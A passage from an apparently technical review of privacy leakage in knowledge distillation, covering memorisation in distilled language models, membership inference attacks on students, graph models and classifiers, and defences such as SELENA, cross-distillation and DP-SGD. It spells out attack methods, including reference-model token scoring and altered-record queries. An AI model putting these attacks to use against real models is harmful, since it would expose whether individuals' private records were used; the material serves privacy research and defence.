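| Small model, ordinary training | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Small model, distilled | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The distilled models memorised less than half as much as models of the same size with ordinary training, and they predicted new text slightly better. Very little of the teacher's memorisation passed to the student. In the Pythia experiment, the teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them.

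Most of the text the student memorised was easy to memorise. Of its 706 memorised passages, 676 were also memorised by both other models. These tended to be repetitive, so a file-compression program could shrink them a lot.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training target. Ordinary training rewards a model for putting all its probability on the actual next token, even in a passage that a small model cannot predict well. The small model trained this way therefore gave some passages a high probability even though its predictions on them were still uncertain overall. A student that matches soft labels can instead spread its probability over several tokens, and then does not reproduce the passage.

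The memorised passages were also predictable before distillation. A simple classifier that used only the teacher's loss and the compressibility of the text found every memorised passage in its test data. A quarter of the test passages were memorised, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the full dataset. At the same error rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,000 of the million passages along with the 706 memorised ones, so removing everything it flagged would still discard only about 0.3% of the passages. When the researchers removed the 706 passages and distilled again, the new student memorised only four others.

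They also tested hard labels. For a language model, the teacher generates a continuation from the start of each passage, and the student trains on that continuation. The student's overall rate was again 0.07%, but it reproduced 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for soft labels. If the teacher has memorised a passage, its continuation is the private text itself. Hard labels are therefore not the safer choice for language models, even though making soft labels more like hard ones reduced leakage in Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers.

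A smaller study by Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, found the same overall pattern with GPT-2. The teacher trained on 10,000 of the Databricks records and could reproduce 65.4% of the training answers that Singh tested. The smaller models trained on the same records:

| Student's weights | Ordinary training | Soft labels | The teacher's written answers | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
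| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| 360 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

These rates are far higher than those for web text, probably because the dataset was small and many answers were short. The benefit of ordinary soft labels nearly disappeared for the largest student. Reverse KL worked best at every size, which agrees with the membership results above.

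### Why low memorisation does not rule out membership inference

Reproduction rates and membership attack scores measure different things, so a student that reproduces 0.07% of its training passages is not necessarily safer than one on which a membership attack scores 0.83. A reproduction test checks whether the model will write out a private text, while membership inference checks whether the model treats the text differently because it was trained on it. Training can have a much smaller effect on the model and still make membership inference possible.

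Suppose a student gives each of 50 tokens in a private passage a probability of 0.40 if the passage was in the teacher's data and 0.32 if it was not. For the whole passage, the ratio between the two probabilities is $(0.40/0.32)^{50}$, or about 70,000. An attacker who knows what to expect from both kinds of student could probably detect this difference. But if another token has a probability of 0.45 at even one position, the student will choose it instead, and the reproduction test will record no memorisation.

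A model may also correctly complete a list of consecutive dates or a standard legal notice without having trained on that particular copy, so reproducing such text is weak evidence of membership.

*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* measured membership inference and verbatim reproduction in the same students and found that the two often disagreed. Membership attacks worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with an area under the curve close to 0.90, and scored below 0.60 on classification, summaries and questions answered from a supplied text. But verbatim reproduction was highest on classification and questions answered from a supplied text. This is probably because the prompt nearly determines the answer in these tasks, so a student can produce the right words without having learned anything about the private record.

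The study also reports that students memorise 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorises. More precisely, this is the share of samples for which the student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens, out of 32. A sample counts if both models reproduced only three tokens, but not if the teacher reproduced 32 and the student 30. The figure shows that some memorisation passes to students, but it is not the share of private texts that an attacker could extract.

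Borkar and colleagues show that an owner who intends to train a small model on private text anyway can make the model less likely to recite that text by using distillation. They did not run membership inference, so their results do not show that distillation hides members.

### Private answers that only the teacher sees

In on-policy distillation, the student is trained on answers it generates itself. At each position in an answer, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and the student is trained to match them. In a recent variant, the teacher also receives a reference answer that the student is never given. Lu and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose teacher model is given confidential clinical notes while it corrects a student that is given only the description of the case.

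Here the teacher has not trained on the private records, which affect the student only through the teacher's corrections. The attacker wants to know whether a given prompt and reference answer were among the records used. Lu and colleagues tested this on fifteen students, made by training each of five models separately on mathematics, medical questions and programming. Each test had 512 members and 512 non-members.

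The usual attack, which measures the student's loss on the reference answer, scored 0.516 on one of the mathematics students, barely better than guessing. Training never directly raises the probability of the reference answer, because the student is trained on its own wording. It may learn the reference's method without becoming more likely to write the reference itself.

The average loss on fresh answers from the student did no better, at 0.502. Two things hide the evidence. Training on other problems of the same kind raises many of the same probabilities, and the effect of a single record is concentrated in a few tokens, so it disappears in the average. The attack that Lu and colleagues developed deals with both:

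1. Train eight reference models in the same way as the target, on similar records that do not include the ones to be tested.
2. Give the target the prompt and the reference answer, and have it write eight new answers.
3. For each token $y_t$ in these answers, compare the target's probability, given only the prompt and the preceding tokens, with the highest probability from any reference model:

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(y_t) - \max_k\, \log p_k(y_t)$$

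4. Average these gaps, counting positive ones in full and multiplying negative ones by 0.04.

For example, if the target gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the highest reference model gives it 0.3, the gap is 0.69 and counts in full. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, the gap is −0.69 but adds only −0.03. Positive gaps are given more weight because they are rare and informative. In one experiment, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, but about 83% of the largest gaps came from members.

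A target that never trained on the record will sometimes exceed all eight reference models by chance, especially when the models disagree a lot. The small negative term corrects for this, because negative gaps also grow when models disagree. Adding this term raised the average area under the curve from 0.843 to 0.875.

The strongest existing attack on each student averaged 0.614. The best existing attack averaged 0.826 when applied to the same fresh answers, so most of the improvement came from examining what the student writes rather than from the new way of scoring it. The new attack found 46.5% of members on average at a 1% false positive rate, and 74% on the most exposed medical student.

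This attacker needs to know a lot, including the teacher, the training settings and the full record, but weaker versions of the attack also worked. When the attacker could see only the text that the student produced, without probabilities, the area under the curve was between 0.66 and 0.85. Training the reference models on a different collection of mathematics problems gave an area between 0.72 and 0.88.

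The mathematics students trained on only 512 problems, about eight times each, which probably made them easier to attack. But a larger dataset is not enough to protect a student. The medical students trained on 16,384 records, about four times each, and one of them had the highest score of all, 0.966.

Lu and colleagues also tested two defences on their smallest Qwen3 model. LoRA is a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The other defence combined LoRA with DP-SGD's clipping and noise, at an epsilon of about 8. "Gain" is the improvement over the model before distillation, in percentage points:

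| Task and training | Gain | Area under the curve | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all weights | 5.00 | 0.916 | 41.8% |
| Mathematics, LoRA | 2.50 | 0.646 | 9.8% |
| Mathematics, LoRA with noise | 1.67 | 0.490 | 1.4% |
| Medical questions, all weights | 3.98 | 0.967 | 74.0% |
| Medical questions, LoRA | 2.46 | 0.787 | 26.8% |
| Medical questions, LoRA with noise | 0.04 | 0.504 | 2.3% |
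| Programming, all weights | 0.57 | 0.847 | 43.4% |
| Programming, LoRA | 0.14 | 0.659 | 14.6% |
| Programming, LoRA with noise | 0.07 | 0.510 | 2.7% |

Noise reduced the attack to near guessing but removed almost all of the benefit of training on medical questions and programming, and a model that has learned almost nothing from its records leaks little information about them. On mathematics, the model kept a third of the gain, but the test had only 30 questions with eight attempts at each, so a gain of 1.67 points is only four more correct answers out of 240.

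### Models that teach themselves

In self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation, the same model acts as the teacher when its prompt includes the reference answer and as the student when it does not. Lu and colleagues found that this leaked less than using a separate, larger teacher, but the leak grew as training continued. Between 25 and 100 training steps, the area under the curve rose from 0.594 to 0.699. In a comparable run with a larger teacher, it rose from 0.726 to 0.877.

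Li and Wang (2026) attacked self-distilled models in *OP-Print* without training reference models. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 mathematics problems and used 500 others as non-members. Their attack has the model write an answer, then compares the model's predictions along that answer with and without the reference solution in the prompt. If the model has already trained on the problem, the reference solution should change its predictions less.

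The best version of this attack averages the largest disagreement in each of 32 answers. Its area under the curve was 0.594, 0.611 and 0.587 for the three model sizes, while standard attacks scored at most 0.529. At a false positive rate of 5%, this version found 10% to 13% of members.

Li and Wang tested an attack that uses only text, cutting the model's answers off at various points and having it finish them several times. The endings were slightly more alike for members, giving an area under the curve of 0.554 to 0.575. This signal is real but too weak to support an accusation against one person. Lu and colleagues reached 0.699 by using reference models against a self-distilled student, also a Qwen3 model trained on about 500 mathematics problems, so the text-only scores are not an upper limit on the leak. The two training runs were not identical, but the comparison suggests that trained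 reference models matter here as much as they do for classifiers.

### Graph models

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as people and their friendships. A graph neural network classifies each node using its own features and those of its neighbours. Looking up neighbours is slow, so developers sometimes distil such a network into a simpler student that uses only the node's own features. It is not obvious that such a student would reveal anything about the graph its teacher trained on.

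*Unveiling Graph Copycats* (Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four types of graph network and eight datasets of citations, shared purchases, co-authors and social connections. The attacker sees the student's probabilities for a node and trains another model, without distillation, on a similar graph. Differences between the two models' answers may show what the student learned from its teacher.

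The attack combined the teacher's and student's answers, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct them, and labelled a node as a member if the reconstruction was poor. It could be very successful when the teacher and student trained on the same graph. With one type of teacher, the area under the curve was 0.96 to 0.97 on three citation datasets, but considerably lower on some others, including the social network. The student had trained on the private nodes itself, so these results do not show that information passed through the teacher.

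Agbaje and colleagues also report that removing the comparison model reduced the attack's score on one dataset from 0.96 to 0.13, and conclude that this model is crucial. But 0.13 is far below 0.5, so the attack was usually wrong in a consistent way. Reversing its answers would give a score of 0.87, so most of the information was available without the comparison model.

The fairer test of the defence used separate graphs for the teacher and student. For each node, the attack estimated a score that non-members would rarely exceed, and called the node a member if its actual score was higher. The attack's area under the curve ranged from 0.51 to 0.80, depending on the dataset and the type of network. A student can leak information about a graph it was not trained on, but in many cases the leak was small.

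The study's headline result is stronger, with up to 90% of accusations correct at a false positive rate of 1%. This figure is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because the share of correct accusations was close to 88.9% in nearly every experiment, including those where the area under the curve was barely above 0.5. An attacker who accused nodes at random would also be right 88.9% of the time if the test had eight members for every non-member. If that was the mix, even in the best result the attack flagged members at only about 1.2 times the rate of non-members.

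Adding random noise to the input features barely changed the attack's success unless the noise was large enough to harm the student's accuracy. Adjusting the temperature also gave little protection, and no single temperature was safest for all four types of network.

Besides membership, an attacker may try to infer which nodes in a graph are linked. Agbaje and colleagues tested this by checking whether the student made similar predictions for pairs of nodes. On one citation dataset, the attack had an area under the curve of 0.875, although the student never used links to make its predictions. The teacher and student had trained on the same graph in this test. Linked nodes also often have similar features, so a model that had learned nothing from the teacher might make similar predictions for them too. The researchers compared the attack only with random guessing, so it is unclear how much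 of its success came from distillation.

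## What if there is no public reference data?

An owner without suitable public data can collect the teacher's answers on unlabelled private records, artificial records, or the teacher's own training records. Hospitals and banks often face this choice because outsiders rarely publish records like theirs. Each source creates a new way for private information to reach the student.

### Private records without labels

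In the original design of DMP, the reference records are also private, and the student trains on them directly. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr expected the soft labels to protect these records, because the student learns the teacher's prediction for each person instead of the true label, and membership attacks usually exploit a model's memorization of true labels.

To test this, they ran their white-box attack on the reference data and gave the attacker half of it in advance:

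| Dataset and network | Attack accuracy on the reference records | Attack accuracy on the teacher's records |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| Texas | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 50.9% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-100, small DenseNet | 53.0% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 53.9% | 51.3% |

They concluded that DMP poses no membership risk to its reference data. But on CIFAR-10, the attack did better on the reference pictures than on the pictures DMP is meant to protect. On Purchase and Texas, some of the attack's success may come from the entropy rule, which selects records that are easy to classify. The Purchase student was therefore right on 80.8% of its reference records and 74.1% of fresh ones, a difference an attacker could use even if the student had memorised nothing.

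Jagielski and colleagues ran a stronger test on CIFAR-10, using LiRA against students whose own training pictures were private. The best informed of their three attackers had the exact teacher, another knew only that the teacher was one of a few models, and the least informed had to train substitute teachers on similar data. Attacks worked less well when the attacker knew less, but even the least informed attacker could identify up to 1% of the student's training pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times as many as guessing would find. A DMP owner should expect this least informed attacker, since the teacher is secret.

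The two results are compatible. An attacker who accuses only at that strict threshold classifies 50.45% of a balanced set of records correctly, which is close to guessing. Yet if the true-positive rate were the same on DMP's 25,000 CIFAR-10 reference pictures, the attacker would correctly identify 250 of them. Soft labels can hide a reference record's true label, but not the fact that the student trained on it. An owner should therefore treat private reference data as exposed training data.

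### Artificial records

Another option is to generate the reference data. A generative adversarial network has two parts: a generator that turns random numbers into images, and a second network that tries to tell those images from real ones. As the two train against each other, the generator's images become more realistic. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained such a network on the 25,000 private CIFAR-10 pictures and used its images to distil an AlexNet student:

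| Reference data | Student's accuracy | White-box attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 generated images | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| 25,000 generated images | 56.8% | 51.3% |
| 37,500 generated images | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| 25,000 real pictures | 65.0% | 51.3% |

With equal numbers of images and the same attack accuracy, using generated images lowered the student's accuracy by 8.2 points. Adding another 12,500 generated images raised it by only 0.7 points. The student was still more accurate than the model trained with adversarial regularisation, which reached 53.4% at a similar level of attack success.

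Chourasia and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network. With generated images, their student reached 75.5% accuracy and the best attack was right 52.6% of the time. With real images, the figures were 82.2% and 51.4%. To get the result with generated images, they had to replace the KL loss with the mean squared difference between the teacher's and student's outputs. Neither group tried generated records on Purchase or Texas, so these experiments provide no evidence about hospital records, for which public data is hardest to find.

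The generator is also a privacy risk, because it trains on the private data with no protection. If it memorises a private picture, it can produce a near-copy for the reference data, and such inputs leak the most. An owner who generates reference data should compare it with the private data and remove close matches.

Data-free distillation avoids showing the private data to the generator and fits the generator to the teacher instead. Aerni and colleagues describe the method as a loop:

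1. Train a teacher on the private data.
2. Train a generator to produce images that look familiar to the teacher by some internal measure. Many networks store the average and spread of their internal signals during training, for example, and the generator can learn to make images that produce similar values.
3. Collect the teacher's soft labels on the generated images and train the student on them.
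4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the student stops improving.

The student never receives a private record, and the generated images can look like noise. Some papers on data-free distillation show generated and private images side by side and present the lack of resemblance as evidence of privacy. Aerni and colleagues call such visual arguments highly misleading. They knew of no earlier work that had tested the method against membership inference, and tested it themselves.

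The earlier example of logistic regression shows why the appearance of the inputs can't establish that the student is safe from attack. Enough exact scores can be used to recover all of the teacher's weights, even if the inputs are images of random noise. A student that fits those scores exactly becomes a copy of the teacher, so any attack that works on the teacher works equally well on the student.

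A student cannot recover a large neural network so neatly, but the teacher's output for any image still depends on weights learned partly from the private records. Unfamiliar images may even be worse than ordinary ones, as CIFAR-100 reference images were for a CIFAR-10 teacher.

### Reusing the teacher's own records

The simplest way to avoid collecting new data is self-distillation, in which the student trains on the same records as the teacher. This gives little protection, because the teacher has memorised those records. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class of Alice's record a probability of 0.99, but would have given it 0.60 if it had not trained on her record. The student then trains on Alice's record with a label of 0.99, which is nearly the same as training on the true label.

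Chourasia and colleagues tried training the student on the teacher's own records and found that this did not reduce the risk enough. A student that reused all of the records was more accurate than the undefended model, a known benefit of distillation, but attacks on it still worked. Jagielski and colleagues ran LiRA on self-distilled CIFAR-10 models that learned from a mixture of soft labels and true labels. Attacks became slightly more successful as the soft labels received more weight. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the second round of training reinforces what the teacher memorised in the first.

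Alternatively, the owner can split the private data, training the teacher on one part and using the other as reference data. Both models then have less data to learn from, and the student's records are only weakly protected, like any private reference data. Chourasia and colleagues tried this, giving the student between 7% and 50% of the records. They got a worse balance of accuracy and privacy than when they used every record for both purposes, with several teachers.

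### SELENA: labels from models that never saw the record

Several defences reuse all the private records while avoiding the teacher's memory of them. They train more than one teacher and label each record using only teachers that did not train on it. The best known is SELENA, which Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, built as follows:

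1. Decide on a number of teachers, $K$, and a smaller number, $L$. For each private record, pick $L$ teachers at random that will not train on it.
2. Train each teacher on all the records it is allowed to use.
3. For each record, average the answers of the $L$ teachers that did not train on it. This average is the record's soft label.
4. Train one student on all the private records with these soft labels. Release the student, and delete the teachers and the labels.

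For SELENA, Tang and colleagues used 25 teachers and excluded each record from 10 of them, so each teacher trained on about 60% of the data. Because the subsets overlap, each teacher trains on far more data than if the owner divided the records among the teachers. Aerni and colleagues describe SELENA as an imitation of PATE that needs neither public data nor noise.

The table below uses Tang and colleagues' example of five teachers and three records, with each record left out of two teachers' training data. The probabilities are invented and are for the record's correct class. Bold marks the teachers that did not train on the record.

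| Record | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Teacher 3 | Teacher 4 | Teacher 5 | Soft label | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | **0.60** | **0.70** | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.97 | **0.85** | **0.91** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| C | **0.20** | **0.30** | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

Record C is unusual, and a model that has not trained on it usually gets it wrong. Its soft label of 0.25 is what a non-member would receive. Averaging all five teachers would give 0.68, which would reveal that most of them had memorised it. When Tang and colleagues averaged all the teachers on real data, their best attack was right 62% to 69% of the time. When they used only the teachers that had not trained on each record, the attack's accuracy fell to between 50.3% and 50.8%.

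### Why SELENA needs a student

Those last figures are for the teachers answering queries directly as a group, before distillation. For a query that exactly matches a private record, the group uses the 10 teachers that did not train on it. For any other query, it uses the 10 teachers assigned to a randomly chosen private record. Tang and colleagues proved that an attacker who sends the exact record only once learns nothing from the answer, because the answer has the same distribution whether or not the record was in the data.

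But the attacker can easily get round this by changing one pixel. The altered picture no longer matches any private record, so the group answers using 10 teachers chosen almost at random, about six of which trained on the original. This trick raised attack accuracy to 60.8% on Purchase, 64.1% on Texas and 66.0% on CIFAR-100. An attacker can also send the same record repeatedly, since the answer stays the same for a member but varies for a non-member.

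Distillation closes both routes, since the student is a single fixed model with no list of private records to check. Altering the record gave the attacker no advantage over querying it unchanged. However, the student trains on the private records, so its answers on them tend to be closer to their soft labels than they would be on other records. The best single-query attack was right 53.3% of the time against the Purchase student and 50.3% against the group of teachers.

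The proof applies to the student only in part. It caps the attacker's average success at one half plus two terms that measure how closely the student reproduces the group's answers, and it covers only a single query on the record itself. Tang and colleagues give a counterexample for several queries, in which two records are almost identical but have different labels. If only one of them is in the data, the model is likely to give that one's label for both, so the attacker can work out which one it was. They argue that such pairs are rare. Only six of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures had a test picture with a different label within the smallest distance they examined.

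The example with five teachers shows a more general way for information to leak. Teachers 1, 2 and 3 trained on record A. Teachers 2 and 3 produce the soft label for B, and teachers 1 and 2 produce the one for C. Record A can therefore affect the student through the labels of B and C, although it does not affect its own label. Information about the red parrot picture leaked in the same way, through a teacher's answers on other red pictures.

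### How well SELENA worked

Tang and colleagues ran ordinary attacks, attacks that use only the predicted class, and an adaptive attack. The adaptive attacker, who knows half of the private records, trains a copy of the SELENA teachers on them, estimates the soft label of the record in question, and compares it with the student's answer. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest attack on each model:

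| Dataset | Undefended: accuracy | Undefended: attack | Adversarial regularisation: accuracy | Adversarial regularisation: attack | SELENA: accuracy | SELENA: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 83.2% | 67.3% | 78.5% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 54.3% |
| Texas | 52.3% | 66.0% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 74.8% | 71.5% | 59.0% | 74.6% | 58.3% |

SELENA reduced accuracy by at most 3.9 points and slightly raised it on Texas, where averaging several teachers helped. It also protected better against attacks than early stopping did. When Tang and colleagues stopped training an ordinary CIFAR-100 model at SELENA's accuracy, attacks on that model were right 63.6% of the time.

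The adaptive attack had its largest effect on CIFAR-100, raising attack accuracy from 55.1% to 58.3%. That attacker has to estimate the soft labels, so the full leak may be larger. Tang and colleagues did not test attackers who have the student's weights.

Excluding each record from more teachers improves privacy but gives each teacher less data. On Purchase, increasing $L$ from 5 to 15 with 25 teachers reduced the success of the best single-query attack from 55.7% to 51.6%, and the student's accuracy from 79.8% to 77.3%.

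SELENA's main drawback is its training time. On one graphics processor, an ordinary CIFAR-100 model took 1.8 hours to train, adversarial regularisation took 23.5 and SELENA took 29.6. An owner with 25 processors could train SELENA's teachers at the same time and finish in about 3 hours. Using five teachers instead of 25 takes less computation, but on Purchase it lowered model accuracy by 1.6 points and made the attack 2 points more accurate. The released student takes no longer to run than an ordinary model.

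All of these results are average accuracies. The 2024 paper *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* used the stricter measure, the share of members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate, and found that SELENA reduced it from 12.46% to 1.72%. This is a large improvement, but 1.72% is still 17 times what guessing would achieve. It also does not measure the risk to the most exposed records, which Aerni and colleagues attacked separately.

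### Cross-distillation and complementary distillation

Chourasia and colleagues independently developed a similar defence called knowledge cross-distillation. They divide the private data into $n$ separate parts and train $n$ teachers, each on all but one part. Each teacher then labels the part it did not train on, and a single student learns from all the labelled parts. With 15 parts, each teacher trains on 93% of the data, compared with 60% in SELENA, but each record's soft label comes from only one teacher. On CIFAR-10, they tried values of $n$ from 2 to 15, and 15 worked best.

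The student may also learn from the true labels. If $H$ is the student, $F_i$ is the teacher that did not train on record $x$, and $y$ is the true label, the student minimises the total over all records of

$$\alpha\,L\big(H(x), F_i(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(H(x), y\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss such as the KL loss. At $\alpha = 1$, the student uses only soft labels. At $\alpha = 0$, it is an ordinary undefended model.

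Chourasia and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ so that the student was about as accurate as a DMP student with separate reference data. They did not use DMP's entropy rule in this comparison. The attack figures are for the most successful attack on each model:

| Dataset | Undefended: accuracy | Undefended: attack | DMP: accuracy | DMP: attack | Cross-distillation: accuracy | Cross-distillation: attack |
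|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 77.0% | 74.3% | 75.4% | 57.5% | 75.7% | 59.5% |
| Texas | 52.5% | 70.0% | 51.9% | 56.5% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 51.4% | 82.2% | 56.2% |

On Purchase and Texas, cross-distillation came close to DMP without needing extra records. On CIFAR-10, it was as accurate as DMP but clearly easier to attack. The student classified 94.0% of its private pictures correctly but only 82.2% of new ones. This gap probably comes from the true labels, since a teacher that has not trained on a picture would be right far less than 94% of the time. The gap explains most of the leak, because an attacker who checked only whether the student's answer was correct was right 55.6% of the time. A higher $\alpha$ would probably narrow the gap but reduce accuracy somewhat.

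Duplicates weaken the defence. If two copies of a record fall into different parts, each copy gets its label from a teacher that trained on the other. The same can happen in SELENA, which randomly chooses the excluded teachers for each copy separately. An owner should therefore remove duplicates or keep them together. Chourasia and colleagues also warn that they tested randomly chosen records, so their results may not apply to outliers or members of small classes.

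Complementary distillation, proposed in *Resisting membership inference attacks through knowledge distillation* (Zheng, Cao and Wang, 2021), follows the same principle. It takes all its reference inputs from the private data, which it splits into parts, and gets each record's soft label from a teacher trained on the other parts. Zheng, Cao and Wang also propose a variant, pseudo complementary distillation, which takes nearly 40% less time to train. They report that both versions balance privacy and accuracy better than DMP, adversarial regularisation, dropout and DP-SGD.

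*MIST* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2023) applies a related comparison during training and does not need a student. It divides the data among several copies of a model and trains each copy on its own part. It then adjusts each copy so that its answers on its own records move closer to the average answers of the other copies, which did not train on those records in that round. The copies are then averaged into one model, and the next round starts. The adjustment barely changes the answers on typical records, because the copies already agree on them, so it mainly affects unusual records, where it is needed most.

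### Repeated distillation and masked confidence

Mazzone and colleagues proposed in 2022 to distil repeatedly, with each student becoming the teacher of the next, and to combine this with confidence masking, which hides or distorts the final model's output probabilities. If every round uses reference data chosen independently of the private records, later rounds cannot add information about who was in the original data, but they may not remove much either. If the rounds reuse the private records, each new student trains on them again, which the findings on self-distillation suggest can reinforce memorisation.

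Masking also leaves the predicted class unchanged, and an attacker can use that class alone. One such attack sends many slightly altered versions of a record and counts how often the model still predicts the correct class, since a model's predictions tend to be more stable around records it was trained on. Tang and colleagues tested this on MemGuard, a defence that adds misleading noise to the reported probabilities without changing the top class. On Purchase, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the best attack based on probabilities from 67.3% to 58.7%. An attack that used only the predicted class was still right 65.8% of the time, the same as against an undefended model.

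## How do these defences compare with noisy training when the most exposed records are tested?

Aerni and colleagues tested five defences that have no privacy proof, including SELENA and data-free distillation, on the kinds of record most likely to leak. All five exposed these records far more than earlier tests had suggested. DP-SGD exposed them much less at similar accuracy, even with too little noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

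### Three faults in earlier tests

Aerni and colleagues criticise earlier tests for averaging an attack's success over a whole dataset. The average does not show a patient whether a model reveals their own record, and the safety of other patients' records does not protect them.

Many tests also used outdated attacks, or did not adapt a good attack to the defence. For example, HAMP replaces a model's probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA depends on those probabilities, and found only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A simple attack that checked only whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted and mirrored versions of a picture found almost three times as many. Research on other privacy attacks has the same problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that simple changes to the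 loss and learning rate of attacks that reconstruct training data revealed substantially more leakage.

The last complaint is that researchers compared their defences with badly tuned DP-SGD. None of the original papers on the five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Such papers typically used the 2016 version of the algorithm, with enough noise for an epsilon of about 4 to 8. Aerni and colleagues argue that researchers should instead compare a defence that has no proof with a DP-SGD model whose proof has also been sacrificed for accuracy. DMP's original comparison had a similar weakness, since its best DP-SGD model was 12.8 points less accurate than DMP.

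### How a defence can expose one person and still pass

Aerni and colleagues call their absurd defence, which reveals only whether one person is in the data, "name and shame". Suppose that person is Alice. An attacker flags the other members at the same rate as non-members. If there are $n$ members including Alice, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) satisfy

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{1 + (n-1)\,\text{FPR}}{n} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

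Adding more people to the dataset brings the two rates closer together, but does nothing for Alice.

Exposure is also very uneven in real models. Aerni and colleagues took 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used 64 of them as shadow models to attack the rest with LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members overall. They also calculated the rates separately for each picture, across the models trained with and without it, and found a true positive rate of 99.9% for the most exposed picture.

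The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, or a boat on land. In hospital data, the equivalent might be a patient with a wrong diagnosis or a rare combination of conditions.

### The canary test

Few researchers can train 20,000 models, especially for a defence like SELENA, which needs 25 teachers for every student. But measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1% requires thousands of guesses about non-members. Aerni and colleagues get enough guesses from far fewer models by attacking many canaries, each meant to be about as exposed as the worst real record:

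1. Choose 500 canaries, and put the other 49,500 CIFAR-10 training pictures in every training set.
2. Train 64 models with the defence, placing each canary in a random half of them.
3. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.
4. Calculate the attack's success on the canaries alone.

This produces 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false positives. The shadow models use the same defence as the target, so for a distillation defence, LiRA compares students with other students, as End-to-End LiRA does.

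The canaries should not make each other easier to learn. If all 500 showed boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and no longer need to memorise each picture. Pictures with random wrong labels avoid this problem because there is no pattern to learn. On undefended models, attacks on 500 such canaries succeeded about as often as attacks on the single most exposed real picture. Attacks on the 500 most exposed real pictures had a true positive rate of only 63%, because few pictures are as exposed as the top one.

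### Canaries for SELENA and data-free distillation

SELENA takes each record's soft label from teachers that did not train on that record, so a wrong label alone does not make a strong canary. LiRA's true positive rate was 13.8% with mislabelled canaries, compared with 6.8% for ordinary pictures. Aerni and colleagues therefore looked for leaks through other, similar records.

Suppose the private data contains a picture of a cat labelled "frog" and a copy of the same picture labelled "cat". SELENA uses ten teachers to label the copy, and on average six of them trained on the "frog" version. Those six tend to answer "frog", and the student learns this from the copy's soft label. The teachers would probably answer "cat" if the "frog" version were not in the data. An attacker can therefore tell from the student's answer whether the "frog" version was a member.

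Aerni and colleagues planted 250 pairs like this and attacked only the mislabelled picture in each. The true positive rate rose to 52.7%. Each copy was in only half of the training sets, and the attack works mainly when the copy is present, so a nearly perfect attack would be expected to reach about 50%. When every training set contained a copy of each canary with the same wrong label, the rate was 99.7%, but that test resembles deliberate poisoning more than a natural dataset.

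Tang and colleagues argued that such pairs are rare, but Aerni and colleagues found several natural examples in CIFAR-10, including pictures of a hairless cat and a small dog that look alike. Even one such pair matters to an owner who has promised privacy to everyone.

They also attacked SELENA's group of teachers directly. Querying a mislabelled picture itself worked no better than guessing, as Tang and colleagues' proof implies, but querying the most similar other picture in the training data worked significantly better, even when they had not planted any copies.

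The canaries used to test data-free distillation were ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The student trains only on generated images and never receives the private pictures or their labels, but LiRA still identified 72.2% of the canaries, compared with 1.3% of ordinary members. The information can only have come through the teacher, which shaped both the generated images and their soft labels. Aerni and colleagues did not investigate the exact route, but the result fits Behrens and Zdeborová's finding that soft labels can pass on randomly assigned labels that a teacher has memorised.

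The attack was standard LiRA throughout, so for both defences the increase came entirely from testing more exposed records. Aerni and colleagues tried to build a stronger attack on data-free distillation and failed. They do not claim that their attacks or canaries are the best possible, so the true risk may be higher.

### The results

The other defences in the study were HAMP, RelaxLoss and self-supervised learning. RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level. Self-supervised learning first trains a network on unlabelled pictures, then adds a simple classifier that learns from the labels. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions of it, SimCLR and MoCo, with canaries from a different picture collection and an attack on the network's internal features. They tuned the defences' privacy settings for the most privacy possible while keeping accuracy at 88% or higher.

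| Defence | Accuracy | Ordinary members found by LiRA | Canaries found by the adapted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
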